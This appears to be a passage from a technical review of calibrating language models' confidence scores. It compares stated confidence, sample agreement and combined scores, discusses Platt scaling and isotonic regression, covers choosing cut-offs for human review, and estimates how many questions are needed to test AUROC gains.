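Hardly anyone has tested the combination on newer models. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) ran a small test in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same TriviaQA questions and kept 99 after checking the answer key. Each model stated a confidence along with its answer. Agreement was the share of three further samples that matched the answer, and the combined score was the unweighted average of the two. The last row for each model shows the result of giving every answer the model's overall accuracy as its score.

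| Model | Score | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated percentage | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.956 |
| | Agreement | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.765 |
| | Combined | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.973 |
| | Overall accuracy (91%) | 0.083 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated percentage | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| | Agreement | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.790 |
| | Combined | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.926 |
| | Overall accuracy (92%) | 0.074 | 0 | 0.500 |

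For DeepSeek Flash, combining improved the Brier score slightly and left ECE about the same. For Sonnet 5, it made all three measures worse, and the combined score's Brier score is barely better than that of a constant prediction. The agreement figures may be too low because answers were compared by text matching, which also wrongly marked several correct answers as errors, such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell".

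With 99 answers in ten bins, the ECE figures are mostly noise. In a bin of ten answers whose true accuracy is 90%, the observed accuracy differs from the true accuracy by about 0.07 on average through chance alone. The two models made only nine and eight errors, and in six of those 17 all the extra samples agreed with the wrong answer.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had more data in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*. The open model gpt-oss-20b marked school science answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers then trained a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) on about 450 human-marked answers. The forest's inputs were stated confidence, agreement over five samples, token probabilities and the length of the student's answer. The researchers corrected the scale of every score, then compared the scores on about 4,100 other answers.

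| Score | Brier | ECE | Largest gap in any bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.194 | 0.051 | 0.259 |
| Agreement | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.279 |
| Learned combination | 0.172 | 0.066 | 0.155 |
| Learned combination with ambiguity | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.100 |

The last row adds a measure of how mixed the human marks were for similar student answers. Cong and colleagues conclude that their combinations are the best calibrated overall. The Brier scores and the largest gaps support this, but agreement alone has the lowest ECE. This is the reverse of the LIAR result, where combining lowered ECE and often raised the Brier score. When the two measures disagree, the Brier score is the better guide.

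*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) combines consistency with token probabilities instead of stated confidence, and reports that the combination has the lowest ECE in nearly all settings. For GPT-4o, however, consistency alone had a lower ECE on two of three question sets (0.300 vs. 0.335 and 0.273 vs. 0.304) and tied on the third.

### Fitting one mapping to the score

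The way to get a probability is to leave the combined score as it is and fit a single mapping from the score to the chance of being right. It needs marked answers, but far fewer than a combiner with several weights. The usual choice is *Platt scaling*, which has two fitted numbers, a and b:

P(right) = σ(a × logit(C) + b)

C is the combined score, with a cap such as 0.99. The number a stretches or compresses the scale, and b shifts it up or down. With the invented values a = 0.6 and b = −0.3, the mapping works like this:

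| Combined score | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.975 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being right | 55% | 68% | 87% | 92% |

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) objects that Platt scaling doesn't apply cleanly to a model's stated confidences, because they are probabilities rather than log-odds. Converting them to log-odds first, as the formula does, mostly answers this objection. The paper instead uses *isotonic regression*, which fits the data with the best set of steps that never go down. Suppose answers scoring 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are right 50%, 70%, 60% and 90% of the time, with equal numbers in each group. Because accuracy drops from 70% to 60%, isotonic regression merges those two groups and gives both 65%.

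Isotonic regression can follow any rising curve, but *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) points out that it has no protection against groups with very few answers. If the three highest-scoring answers in the fitting set happen to be right, it assigns them 100%. Platt scaling is safer with small samples. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Platt scaling lowered the ECE of a model's stated confidence from 0.182 to 0.048 and the Brier score from 0.211 to 0.179. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE to 0.077 and the Brier score to 0.174. The researchers chose isotonic regression for its Brier score, which was lower by only 0.005.

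A mapping with only one fitted number can leave scores badly calibrated. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) corrected the stated confidences of three GPT-4.1 models by dividing their log-odds by a fitted constant. This cut GPT-4.1's ECE from 0.322 to 0.016 on Natural Questions, but only from 0.325 to 0.183 on SimpleQA. GPT-4.1 is probably wrong more often than right on many of the SimpleQA questions where it states high confidence, and dividing log-odds by a positive constant can't move a score from above 50% to below it, which is likely why the correction did worse there. Platt scaling removes this limit because its shift b can move scores across 50%.

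Mbacke and colleagues also trained classifiers on several signals, including agreement over 20 extra samples and how often the model had been right on similar questions. The classifiers had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in all 12 pairings of model and question set, but a lower ECE than the corrected stated confidence in only six, with one tie. Good calibration can therefore come from a mapping on one signal that takes little compute. Extra signals mainly improve the ranking, which an increasing mapping of a single score can't do.

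For a combined score, the procedure is:

1. Fix K, the temperature, the weight and the wording of every prompt.
2. Collect marked answers and check by hand those marked wrong. When Meyer and colleagues did this, DeepSeek Flash's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%. Before the check, correct answers with high confidence had looked like overconfidence.
3. Fit a and b on one part of the answers.
4. Compute the Brier score on answers that played no part in the fitting, and compare it with the Brier score for giving every answer the overall accuracy. If it isn't lower, the score adds nothing.

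As with fitted weights, a change to anything in step 1 or to the model means fitting the mapping again.

### Choosing a cut-off

Many users can do without a probability for each answer, because they only need a cut-off above which the system sends answers out and below which a person checks them. Because the mapping from combined score to probability only rises, any cut-off on the probability corresponds to one on the combined score.

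If a check costs £2, an error that gets through costs £20, and the person checking always catches errors, sending an answer unchecked is worthwhile when (1 − p) × 20 < 2, or p > 0.9, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. With the invented mapping above, this requires a combined score of at least 0.985, which unanimous samples with a stated confidence of 97% would reach. If costs differ between answers, the cut-off must differ too, and setting it requires the probability.

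The alternative is to set a limit on the error rate, such as at most 5% among accepted answers, which doesn't require mapping the score to a probability. The operator lowers the cut-off until the error rate among accepted answers reaches 5%, then measures the rate again on fresh answers, because searching through many cut-offs tends to find one whose error rate was low by chance. Even on fresh answers, 10 errors among 200 accepted answers give a rate of 5% with a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 9%. Sun and colleagues report the largest share of cases a system could accept with at most 5% errors, but they choose the cut-off on the test answers and rightly call the result an upper bound.

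Stated confidence alone offers few places to put a cut-off. Across the 25 pairings in the study, it had a median of six distinct levels, and a typical model gave 58% of the cases the same level. An operator who wants to accept the most confident 70% may find that the only choices are 58% and 85%. Recalibrating can't split answers that share a score, and asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six tests. Adding agreement creates new levels, but unanimous answers still differ only in stated confidence, and the most useful cut-offs are usually among those answers.

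The wording of the confidence prompt can also move answers across a cut-off. When Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence in different but equivalent wordings, between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8.

An operator can see the effect of a cut-off by plotting accuracy on the remaining answers against the share of answers sent to a person. With the best combination, Cong and colleagues raised accuracy on the remaining answers from 70% to about 90% by setting aside 40% of all answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time the teachers have.

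### How much data a test of the gain needs

Anyone who marks answers to fit a mapping can also test whether combining improves the ranking on their own questions. The test needs more data than one might expect. Take 300 answers, with R = 225 right and W = 75 wrong, and a score with an AUROC of A = 0.80. A standard approximation for the variance of the measured AUROC is

[A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (R × W)

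where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) is the chance that two random right answers both outscore one wrong answer, and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) is the chance that one right answer outscores two wrong ones. Here Q₁ = 0.667 and Q₂ = 0.711, so the variance is (0.16 + 5.97 + 5.26) / 16,875 = 0.000675. The standard error is its square root, 0.026, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.85.

In tests by Del and colleagues, combining typically gained four points, which is well within that interval. If the two scores came from separate sets of 300 questions, the standard error of their difference would be 0.026 × √2 = 0.037, almost as large as the gain.

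Testing both scores on the same answers helps, because a set whose errors are unusually easy to detect raises both AUROCs together. If r is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates, the standard error of the difference is 0.026 × √(2(1 − r)). The last column gives roughly how many questions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point gain at the 5% significance level when a quarter of the answers are wrong.

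| Correlation r | Standard error of the difference, 300 questions | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate questions) | 0.037 | 2,000 for each score |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.016 | 400 |

A combined score and one of its parts should be strongly correlated, so a few hundred questions may be enough. A model that makes fewer errors may require more.

In practice, r is unknown, and a *paired bootstrap* avoids estimating it. The tester draws questions at random from the marked set, with repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, then computes both AUROCs on it and takes the difference. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Meyer and colleagues did this 2,000 times. For DeepSeek Flash, the interval for the change in AUROC from combining ran from −0.029 to 0.086, and for Sonnet 5 from −0.089 to 0.063. Both intervals include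 a gain of 0.04 and a loss of 0.02.
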